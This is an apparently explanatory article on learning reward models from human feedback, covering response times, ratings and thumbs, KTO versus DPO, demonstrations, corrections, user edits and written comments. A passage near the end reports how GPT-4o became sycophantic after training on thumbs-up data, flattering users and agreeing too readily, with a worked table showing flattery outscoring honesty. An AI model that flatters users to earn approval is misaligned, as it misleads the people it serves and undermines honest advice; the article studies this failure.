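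The reward functions in this test came from people, but the answers came from the drift-diffusion model itself, so the results can't show whether the method works on real human behaviour. The test also limited total time rather than the number of questions, and it reported the gain as a lower error rate, so it doesn't measure how many labels the method saves.

Their method averages several answers to the same pair, whereas language-model datasets usually have one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt it to single answers:

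1. Fit a rough reward model to the choices alone, and call its gap for a pair g₀.
2. Predict the average decision time t for each pair, either with a separate model or from g₀.
3. Fit the final gap g by minimising [choice − (actual time − t) × g₀ − g × t]², summed over all answers.

With a = 1, the third step gives the right gap on average if either g₀ or t is right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so two errors of 10% have about the same effect as one of 1%. Minimising [choice − g × t]² instead would carry any error in t directly into the reward.

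Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are included. In experiments on synthetic or partly synthetic data, their method also beat the usual loss for simple reward functions, small neural networks and preferences between images.

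Pooling response times from people who want different things can also distort the estimate of their average preference. In the earlier example, 51% of people gain 1 from response A and 49% gain 10 from response B, so B is better by 4.39 on average. With a = 1, the ratio of average choice to average time for the whole group puts B ahead by only 0.23, because it weights each person's gap by the time they took, and those who care most answer fastest. Computing the ratio separately for each person and then averaging would give 4.39, but this requires several answers from each person.

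Two later papers address differences between labellers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each labeller their own drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how a model can adapt to a new labeller from a few examples. It proves that this can't be done for every possible labeller from choices alone, but can be done if response times are added and people follow the drift-diffusion model.

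That condition is much easier to accept for snacks than for long texts, because a recorded time includes reading as well as deciding. In the food datasets, the time not spent deciding averaged between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, and ignoring it made little difference. Two responses of 250 words each take about two minutes to read, and ordinary variation in reading speed could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time not spent deciding may depend on the text, but show that small errors in it have little effect on their method.

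A fast answer may also come from someone who didn't read the responses. In the model, this person has a very low threshold, but a developer who assumes the same threshold for everyone will mistake the carelessness for a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength, but also discusses complications in the relationship between the two. Li and colleagues warn that times may be unreliable when paid online workers vary in how attentive they are, and suggest using eye tracking to measure their attention.

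## What can be learned from ratings and thumbs-up or thumbs-down?

Feedback on a single option can show whether that option is any good, which even perfect comparisons, rankings and response times can't, because they only concern the difference between options. Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, and responses C and D, to another prompt, have rewards of −4 and −5. With β = 1, labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time, and C to D just as often. If they instead judge whether each response is acceptable, meaning that its reward is above 0, they approve of A 73% of the time and B 50% of the time, but C only 1.8% and D 0.7%.

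A chatbot needs this level to decide whether to give its best answer or admit that it doesn't have a good one. The level also puts responses to different prompts on one scale. In tasks that can end early, it can determine the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined.

### From reward to rating

The simplest model gives the labeller a threshold θ:

P(labeller approves of A) = logistic(β × [r(A) − θ])

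When an item's reward equals the labeller's threshold θ, approval and disapproval are equally likely. This is the Bradley-Terry model for a choice between the item and an unseen option with reward θ. Approvals therefore identify the reward only relative to the threshold and, like comparisons, don't determine its scale. The examples below set β to 1.

A scale with more points needs more thresholds. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, let people rate a clip of behaviour as bad, average or good, and suggest that this can be less demanding than comparing two clips. Such a scale has two thresholds, one for reaching "average" and one for reaching "good":

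P(rating is at least k) = logistic(r − θₖ)

The common alternative is regression on raw scores. The developer gives each rating a number, such as 0, 1 and 2, and trains the reward model to minimise the squared difference between its output and the labeller's score. The best fit is the average score. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| True reward | Bad (0) | Average (1) | Good (2) | Average score |
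|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 1.95 |

The true rewards are evenly spaced, so a coin toss between the first and third responses has the same expected reward as the second response. But the average scores bunch up near the top of the scale, so regression wrongly favours the second response, valuing it at 1.68 and the toss at 1.47. The threshold model recovers the even spacing because it treats "good" as "at least this good" rather than as a fixed quantity.

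Real ratings do crowd towards the top. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people rated responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many got a 7. If everyone gives two responses a 7, neither regression nor the threshold model can rank them, but only regression treats them as equal.

Regression has the advantage that its output is in the units of the scale, and it ranks responses correctly as long as the same labellers rate all of them. It also extends easily to long sequences of actions. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) fitted the sum of predicted step rewards to a score for the whole trajectory. The model carries a memory from step to step, so it can learn, for example, that treasure is worth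 something only after the agent has picked up a key. However, the paper computed its scores from the true reward, so they have none of the crowding found in human ratings.

### Strict and lenient labellers

Thresholds differ between people. Here is how often two labellers approve of the same two responses:

| | Lenient labeller (θ = 0) | Strict labeller (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Response A, reward 1 | 73% | 27% |
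| Response B, reward 2 | 88% | 50% |

If both labellers rate both responses equally often, a fit with a single threshold shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.80. The error is much larger if the lenient labeller rates only A and the strict one rates only B. A then gets 73% approval and B gets 50%, so the fit puts A ahead by 1 when B is really ahead by 1. Comparisons don't have this problem, because one person judges both responses and their threshold cancels.

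The repair is to give every labeller j their own threshold:

P(labeller j approves of A) = logistic(r(A) − θⱼ)

A 73% approval rate from the lenient labeller now implies a reward of 1 + 0 = 1, and a 50% rate from the strict labeller implies 0 + 2 = 2. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the same formula in 1960 for school tests, with a pupil's ability in place of the reward and a question's difficulty in place of the threshold.

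The developer has to estimate the thresholds too, which requires some overlap in the responses that labellers rate. Suppose one group rates only poems and another rates only code. Adding 2 to the reward of every poem and to the threshold of everyone who rates poems changes none of the predicted approvals, so the developer can't tell from the data whether the poems are bad or their labellers are strict. If both groups also rate some of the same responses, the developer can use those to put the two groups on a common scale. Assigning responses to labellers at random also works, since a labeller who approves of unusually few randomly chosen responses is probably strict.

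Even with perfect overlap, adding the same number to every reward and every threshold doesn't change the predicted ratings, so someone has to choose the zero point. If the developer sets the average threshold to zero, "acceptable" comes to mean acceptable to the average labeller. The lenient labeller would still accept Response A, but the strict one wouldn't. Personal thresholds correct the estimated reward differences between responses, but the developer still has to decide whose standard the system should meet.

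A threshold based on a handful of ratings is unreliable, so shrinking it towards the average helps. On PRISM, most of the benefit of Raj's personal lines came from each person's offset, which corresponds to strictness here. That part of the benefit remained even when he shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the responses. So a developer can predict someone's scores noticeably better just by knowing how strict they are. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the method reduced the typical prediction error by 9.7%.

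When a model uses the same threshold for "good" for every user, differences in strictness can look like differences in what people want. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort users into a few groups by their good and bad labels for clips of simulated walking robots, and learn one reward function per group. With sparse and noisy labels, this worked better for simulated users than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. But their model sets the probability of "good" to the logistic function of the clip's average reward, so everyone has a threshold of zero. Two users who want the same gait could therefore land in different groups because one is stricter. The stricter group's reward would then be lower at every step, and in a task that ends when the robot falls, if the reward per step is low enough, the robot can get a higher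 total reward by falling over.

### Approval relative to expectation

One person's threshold can also move. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers scored every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). They had been told that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog did the same thing, taking a detour that avoided the forbidden squares. These are the scores for the first step of that round:

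| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the forbidden squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted path | −10.8 | −18 |

So the same step earned praise from people who were used to worse and punishment from the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function from reinforcement learning, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

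advantage = Q(state, action) − V(state)

Q and V are the expected totals from the regret model, but calculated for the agent's usual behaviour instead of perfect play. If the bad path is worth 0, the detour 1 and the shortest path 2, the detour's advantage is +1 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −1 for a good dog.

The experiment supports this only in part. Scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from scores in the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The advantage function also predicts a neutral score for a dog that repeats its usual detour, but this dog got the lowest average score. People may judge a step partly against recent behaviour and partly against a fixed standard, such as the instruction to be fast.

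If expectations do follow recent behaviour, ratings change their meaning as the system improves. Suppose the threshold equals the average reward of the system's recent responses. Labellers then approve of a response with a reward of 1 in 73% of cases when that average is 0, 50% when it is 1 and 27% when it is 2. This is the strict-labeller problem again, except that strictness varies over time for the same person instead of between people. The approval rate for a typical response stays at 50% however good the system becomes, so a developer who tracks it will see no progress. Estimating a separate threshold for each period would fix this, provided that labellers also re-rate some old responses to link the periods.

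### TAMER and COACH

Two algorithms for training agents with live feedback take opposite views of what a score means. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, treats it as a sample of a fixed quantity. It learns to predict the score for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, treats the score as an advantage. After each action it changes the agent's parameters by

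learning rate × score × gradient of log P(action)

so praise makes the action more probable, punishment makes it less probable and silence changes nothing.

TAMER and COACH react differently when a trainer gradually stops praising a skill the agent has mastered. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was less than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its estimate of the reward for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying would have made staying more likely.

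COACH also copes with strict trainers. The proof that it converges, at least to a local optimum, allows the trainer to add any amount to the score that doesn't depend on the action. For an agent that chooses among actions by the exponential rule, the average change in an action's standing is proportional to

P(action) × (its score − the average score)

so a trainer who marks everything down by 2 has no effect on average, although individual updates become noisier.

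COACH learns behaviour directly without estimating a reward function, so a developer has none to inspect or reuse on another robot. The proof also requires scores that reflect the long-run consequences of each action, which trainers may not foresee.

In the robot study, COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately tapered the praise, which suits COACH and hurts TAMER. The result is therefore better evidence of how COACH performs with a skilled trainer than with other people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

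### Training language models on good and bad labels

DPO needs pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a language model on single responses with the label "good" or "bad". Let L be log(trained probability / starting probability) for a response, as in DPO, and let z be a reference point. The loss is

good response: w₁ × [1 − logistic(λ × (L − z))]

bad response: w₂ × [1 − logistic(λ × (z − L))]

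The weights w₁ and w₂ allow for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. λ has much the same effect as the KL weight in DPO. (The KTO paper writes it as β and uses λ for the weights.)

KTO is close to the threshold model, with λL as the reward and λz as the threshold. If m is the probability that the threshold model gives to the recorded label, maximum likelihood minimises −log m, whereas KTO minimises 1 − m. When m is 5%, a record's pull on the model is 0.95 under maximum likelihood but only 0.05 under KTO. Labels with a very low m therefore have little effect under KTO, much as they do under the flip likelihood. If those labels are correct but hard to learn, the model will underfit, in which case Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower λ and longer training.

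The reference point z is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, or in other words the average L of the responses the model would currently write. Training thus judges a response relative to the model's usual output, as COACH does. Generating new responses to calculate z would be slow, so the researchers estimate it from the training examples:

1. Take a small batch of prompts and responses, and match each prompt with the response to a different prompt.
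2. Average L over these mismatched pairs.
3. If the average is negative, use 0 instead.

The estimate is biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a person's own reference point would be biased too. That is true, but the two biases may differ. In their experiments the labels came from existing datasets, so the reference point z changed with the model during training and had no connection to what any labeller had expected.

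KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains, typically 2.25 times as strongly. KTO keeps the reference point, but by default gives good and bad examples the same weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples slightly more total weight, because that worked better on most tests. They concede that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value monetary gambles.

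### Does KTO beat DPO?

For most tests, the researchers split existing pairs into one good and one bad example each, so that both methods had the same data. These are the scores of a model with seven billion parameters after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic feedback:

| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
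| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |
| KTO, loss changed to −log m | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

KTO leads by a wide margin on maths and reasoning but only slightly on the other two. In the last row, training on the same good and bad labels with the maximum-likelihood loss produces results close to DPO's. KTO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the shape of its loss, which discounts implausible labels, rather than from replacing comparisons with ratings.

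When GPT-4 judged open-ended responses, KTO and DPO performed similarly if both followed the usual training on examples of good responses. Without that step, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. KTO still beat DPO on Llama-7B with 90% of the good examples discarded and the rest given more weight. With only one response per prompt from a dataset of human feedback, which cut the data by 72%, KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The 90% intervals extend about 3.6 points either side, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

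Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theorem as a reason to prefer KTO when labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. DPO's optimal solution multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/λ), which is about 58 at λ = 0.1. If the starting model was 100 times as likely to write B as A, the trained model will still be more likely to write B. A KTO update always moves the odds towards A, provided that good and bad examples have equal weight. However, the theorem compares DPO's final result with the direction of a single KTO step. DPO's reward also ranks A first, and B remains more likely only because of the KL penalty.

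KTO's developers recommend it when the feedback labels outputs as good or bad, or when preference pairs are noisy and contradictory, and recommend DPO when pairs are clean. All these comparisons come from the developers themselves and used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about which method works better on current models. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the KTO loss to language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

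### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

If ratings and comparisons both reflect the same reward, they should mostly agree. Bansal and colleagues checked this on 500 pairs of responses that people had both rated and compared. To convert ratings into preferences, they treated the higher-rated response as preferred and equal ratings as a tie.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
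| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

In the paper, ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Three quarters of that disagreement involves a tie in just one format, which is unsurprising because people mainly use the top of the seven-point rating scale. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner.

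People also disagree with each other when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues report that one labeller's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings match comparisons 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The two formats therefore disagree about as much as labellers ordinarily disagree with each other, so the 60% figure does not prove that people use different criteria when they rate.

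Ratings and comparisons may reward different qualities. In one example, labellers who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated the responses separately marked it down for not following the instructions. The same study trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the gain in win rate over the original chatbot was 5.3 points for the ratings model and 11.2 for the comparisons model. When people evaluated them by rating, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3. With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the first difference is fairly clear and the second is negligible. A developer who evaluates a system with comparisons may therefore favour training on comparisons only because the formats match.

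Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement. Their labellers rated two responses for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. The same people gave both kinds of feedback in one sitting, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair. Both practices would raise agreement. Even so, labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Comparisons can evidently reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

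They then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength (1, 2 or 3) | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

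The best version of each method did equally well, and combining both kinds of feedback did slightly better. With 2,985 test items, the standard error is around half a point, so only the combined method's lead over plain Bradley-Terry and the gap between the first two rows look dependable.

The main benefit of ratings is that they can give rewards a fixed meaning. RewardBench doesn't measure this, because it only tests whether a model picks the better response of a pair. The regression model's outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful". The rewards from the strongest Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and had no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the regression model for tasks like removing every unhelpful example from a training set.

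### Thumbs from ordinary users

Paid labellers rate what they are given. Users of a chatbot click thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they feel like it, and most of the time they don't. Suppose 1,000 people see each of these two responses:

| | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 700 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 2% | 6% |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 10% | 10% |
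| Thumbs-up | 16 | 42 |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 30 |
| Share of clicks that are thumbs-up | 44% | 58% |

The honest response satisfies more people but gets the worse score. This happens because click rates depend on the response, not simply because annoyed users click more often. If, for every response, 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones clicked, each estimated reward would be too low by ln 5, or about 1.6. A strict labeller would have the same effect, and the error cancels when the developer compares responses.

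OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals can do damage. An update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explains in *expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company says this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI adds that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

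A new signal can have this effect without altering the old one. In the table above, the flattering response scores 0.56 higher than the honest one on thumbs. If the honest response scores 0.5 higher on the primary reward model, adding the two rewards with equal weight leaves the flattering response ahead by 0.06, and training will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users before release, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are among the measures it looks at. These tests had the same weakness as the training signal, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should be expected to do well on a test that counts them. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company decided to launch it because the user tests were positive.

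It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The news article blames overtraining on them, a stronger claim than OpenAI's own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it describes no test that removed the ratings but kept the other changes. Still, the case makes it plausible that user ratings reward flattery.

Developers could ask a random sample of users for ratings, which would remove the distortion from who chooses to click. But users who enjoy flattery would still approve of it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target for a user who takes bad advice because the chatbot praised their plan, since they may click thumbs-up today and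 regret it in a month. It is also much harder to learn from, because by then the user has had many other conversations and the data doesn't show which response they regret.

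## What can be learned from demonstrations, corrections and written comments?

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked a response but not what they wanted instead. People can convey that by doing the task themselves, correcting what the system did or explaining what was wrong. Such feedback contains far more information than a click, but its quality also depends on the person's skill and effort.

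### Demonstrations

In the general choice formula, a demonstration is a single choice among all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that treats each action as a separate choice:

P(action in a state) = exp(β × Q\*(state, action)) / Σ exp(β × Q\*(state, action′))

As in the regret model, Q\* is the expected total reward if the person takes this action and plays perfectly afterwards. The sum covers only the actions available in that state, which are often few, but the developer has to work out perfect play for every candidate reward function.

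The probability of a demonstration is the product of its steps' probabilities, and β is the only term that represents the person's skill. Suppose someone guides a heavy robot arm through five steps to show how to carry a cup. They want the cup held high, which is worth 1 more per step than holding it low, but the arm sags and the cup stays low throughout. With β = 1 and two possible heights at each step, this demonstration has a probability of 0.27⁵, or 0.14%. If low were better by the same amount, the probability would be 0.73⁵, or 21%. A robot that started with even odds would therefore assign a 99.3% probability to the person wanting the cup low.

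The same person would rarely make this mistake in a comparison, because seeing a fault is easier than avoiding it. Shown both movements on video, they would pick the high one 99.3% of the time. Wrong comparisons do little damage because they mostly involve options that are close in reward. If the rewards differ by 1, one wrong answer raises the robot's confidence that the worse option is better from 50% to 73%.

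A bad demonstration misleads more when there are more alternatives that nobody showed. If a demonstration's true reward is 1 lower than that of each of ten other trajectories, and the rival hypothesis makes it 1 higher, the rival's probability rises to 86%, compared with 73% when there is only one other trajectory.

Lowering β for demonstrations to 0.1 helps, because the sagging arm then raises the probability of the wrong hypothesis only to 62%. But skilled demonstrations get the same low weight, and if the arm sags for everyone, ten demonstrations bring the robot back to 99.3% confidence in the wrong hypothesis.

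### Two ways to read a push

A person who corrects a robot is changing what it was already doing. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup 30 cm above a table, and its owner pushes it down to 20 cm. If the push is grounded as the smoothly bent trajectory described earlier, both ends of the movement stay in place, so the push gives no information about where the cup should end up.

The push can mean only that the bent trajectory beats the original, which makes it an ordinary comparison. Jeon and colleagues call this an improvement. They use "correction" for the stronger claim that the bent trajectory beats those from all the other pushes the person could have given:

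P(push) = exp(β × r(bent)) / Σ exp(β × r(bent′))

where the sum runs over every possible push. To see the difference, suppose the ideal height is 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm, all equally likely beforehand. The reward falls by 1 for every 10 cm away from the ideal, β is 1, and the person could have moved the cup to any of the four heights.

| Ideal height | Probability if 20 cm only has to beat 30 cm | Probability if 20 cm has to beat every other height |
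|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 37% | 22% |
| 20 cm | 37% | 51% |
| 30 cm | 13% | 19% |
| 40 cm | 13% | 8% |

If we treat the push as an improvement, we can infer that lower is better but not how much lower. Treating it as a correction also lets us infer that the person wanted 20 cm, because someone who wanted 10 cm could have kept pushing.

That inference fails if the arm is stiff. Suppose the ideal is 10 cm but the owner gives up halfway three times. A robot that treats each push as a correction will then rate 20 cm as 11 times more likely than 10 cm, while one that treats each push as an improvement will still rate the two as equally likely. I would use the weaker assumption, that each push is an improvement, unless pushing the arm all the way takes very little effort.

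### Edits to text

Users of writing assistants correct text in much the same way, and they do it for their own benefit, so developers don't have to pay them. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three uses of an edit:

- The model can learn to imitate the edited text, as if it were a demonstration.
- It can learn to prefer the edited text to its own, for example with DPO.
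- It can learn to avoid responses that need a lot of editing, with the amount of change as a cost.

Training a model to imitate the edited text works badly if the user fixed only some of the problems, because the text may still be far from the best response. Learning from a comparison between the edited text and the original requires only that the edit was an improvement.

Misra and colleagues also give a condition under which edits follow the Bradley-Terry model. Call two versions of a text A and B.

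1. Define the best model as the one that minimises the average editing cost plus the usual KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, it reweights the starting model's probabilities, here by exp(−cost/λ).
2. Assume that users turn A into B more often than B into A, by a factor equal to the best model's probability of B divided by its probability of A.
3. The pair enters the data either because the model wrote A and the user changed it to B, or the other way round. In the ratio of these two probabilities the starting model cancels, which leaves odds of exp((cost of A − cost of B)/λ) in favour of B.

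This is the Bradley-Terry model with negative cost as the reward. The second step is doubtful because deleting text is easier than writing it. Suppose half of all users want an explanation to end with an example and half don't. Of those who get an unwanted example, 40% delete it, but only 10% of those who want an example and don't get one write it themselves. Edits that remove the example are then four times as likely as edits that add it, so the fitted reward is higher for the version without an example by ln 4, or about 1.4, even though users are evenly split.

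A model can also learn from edits without any change to its parameters. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe what each edit suggested about the user, such as a taste for bullet points. For a new document, their method, CIPHER, finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their stored descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct the descriptions.

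They tested this on summaries and emails with a GPT-4 "user" whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. The table gives the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) the user changed over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
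| True preference given in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Applying a single description everywhere made the summaries worse than no learning, since bullet points suit notes on an encyclopedia article but not a story for children. CIPHER's results are still far from those in the last row. In a small check, three people edited 20 summaries to fit a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

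Misra and colleagues adapted the same two tasks to compare the three uses of an edit. Since none is best for every user, they trained several models and let an algorithm choose among them during use. It picks the model with the lowest average amount of editing so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has rarely tried. With simulated users, this did better than any one kind of training.

### Faults that nobody bothers to fix

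A real user also weighs the benefit of an edit against the trouble of making it. A simple model is

P(edit) = logistic(β × [improvement − effort])

With β = 1 and an effort of 2, users correct only 27% of faults that lower the reward by 1. If a developer ignores effort and counts each unedited response as a preference for the faulty version, the fitted reward puts that version ahead by 1 when it is actually behind by 1. A constant effort would act like a lenient labeller's threshold, but effort varies from edit to edit. Reorganising an argument takes much longer than removing a comma, so the data will make bad organisation look more acceptable than it is.

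The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how bad a fault was. Deleting a wrong "not" changes one token, and turning a paragraph into bullet points may change a hundred.

When a user's edit is smaller than a chosen size, CIPHER ignores it and treats the preference description it used as confirmed. Gao and colleagues added this rule because a language model asked to explain a tiny edit tends to output that the user has no preference. The rule would do the most harm with users who make only essential edits. The experiment doesn't test this, because the simulated user rewrote every response that didn't match its preference, however much effort that took.

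### Instructions, evaluations and descriptions

Saying what is wrong can take less work than fixing it. What the system can learn then depends on the kind of remark:

| Kind of remark | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Take the spotted red mushroom" | What to do now |
| Evaluation | "That was a bad choice" | Something the system has already done |
| Description | "Blue mushrooms are bad" | The reward function, in every situation |

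An evaluation works like a rating, with the same problem of strict and lenient speakers. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied the choice between instructions and descriptions. In their game, a guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom in each of H patches, and the guide can see only the first patch. A mushroom's reward is the sum of the weights of its features, such as "blue" or "spotted". The value of a message is

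(1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

Suppose an instruction about one mushroom earns 2 in the first patch but only 0.3 in each later patch, where that mushroom may not grow, while a description earns 1 in every patch. If there is only one patch, the instruction is better. Over four patches, the instruction averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.73 per patch, so the description is better.

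A listener can use this reasoning to infer what a guide has in mind. A guide who gives an instruction is probably thinking about the first patch, so the listener shouldn't generalise much from it. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the weights and the guide's H together.

In the experiment, 99 people learned the weights and then each sent one message to each of 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit two or four. The researchers then measured the average reward that a listener would earn in later patches after a single message, where the maximum was 1.75. A listener that took each message literally earned 0.79, two that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that estimated H earned 0.94.

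The messages also sped up learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent without a message fell short of the best possible total reward by 12.1, compared with 10.2 for an agent that interpreted the message literally and 9.6 for one that used the estimated H.

The guides chose their messages from menus, so the listener always knew what the words meant. The guides had also just learned the exact weights, whereas a person advising a chatbot may never have put their preferences into words.

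### From comment to reward

One way to turn a comment into a reward is to link it to features, as in the mushroom game. If a guide says that "blue" is worth −2, the listener rules out every reward function with a different weight for blue and stays uncertain about the other weights. The comment sets the weight exactly, and the weight also applies to mushrooms that nobody has seen yet. But the reward function has to include the feature already, so "Make the tone more formal" has no effect on a reward function that doesn't measure formality.

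The alternative is to let a language model do the grounding. It rewrites the response to follow the comment, and the developer trains on the result, either by imitation or by treating the new version as the winner of a comparison with the old one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used imitation, for summaries of Reddit posts:

1. An early GPT-3 model wrote a summary, and a labeller described its most important shortcoming.
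2. The model wrote five new versions based on the comment, and then estimated which one followed it best.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen versions, using 5,000 posts.

People then compared summaries of new posts with ones that labellers had written from scratch.

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the original model's summaries | 27.3% |
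| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on rewritten summaries | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

Training on rewrites did at least as well as training on demonstrations, although the human summaries were better. The researchers suggest that the model can imitate rewrites more easily because they resemble its own writing. The lead is only 2.4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7. The much larger gain in the last row came from using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons and 64 attempts at each summary, and it was measured in a separate round of evaluation.

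It is also unclear how much the comments contributed. People preferred the rewrite to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model tried to improve it without a comment, and 63.9% of the time when the model had a comment. Choosing the best of five rewrites raised the second figure to 69.1%, but those rewrites addressed the labeller's main point only 57% of the time. In a test of selection rules, the longest version beat a random choice 65% of the time, while the version the model judged best did so 56% of the time. The people judging the summaries may therefore have partly rewarded length.

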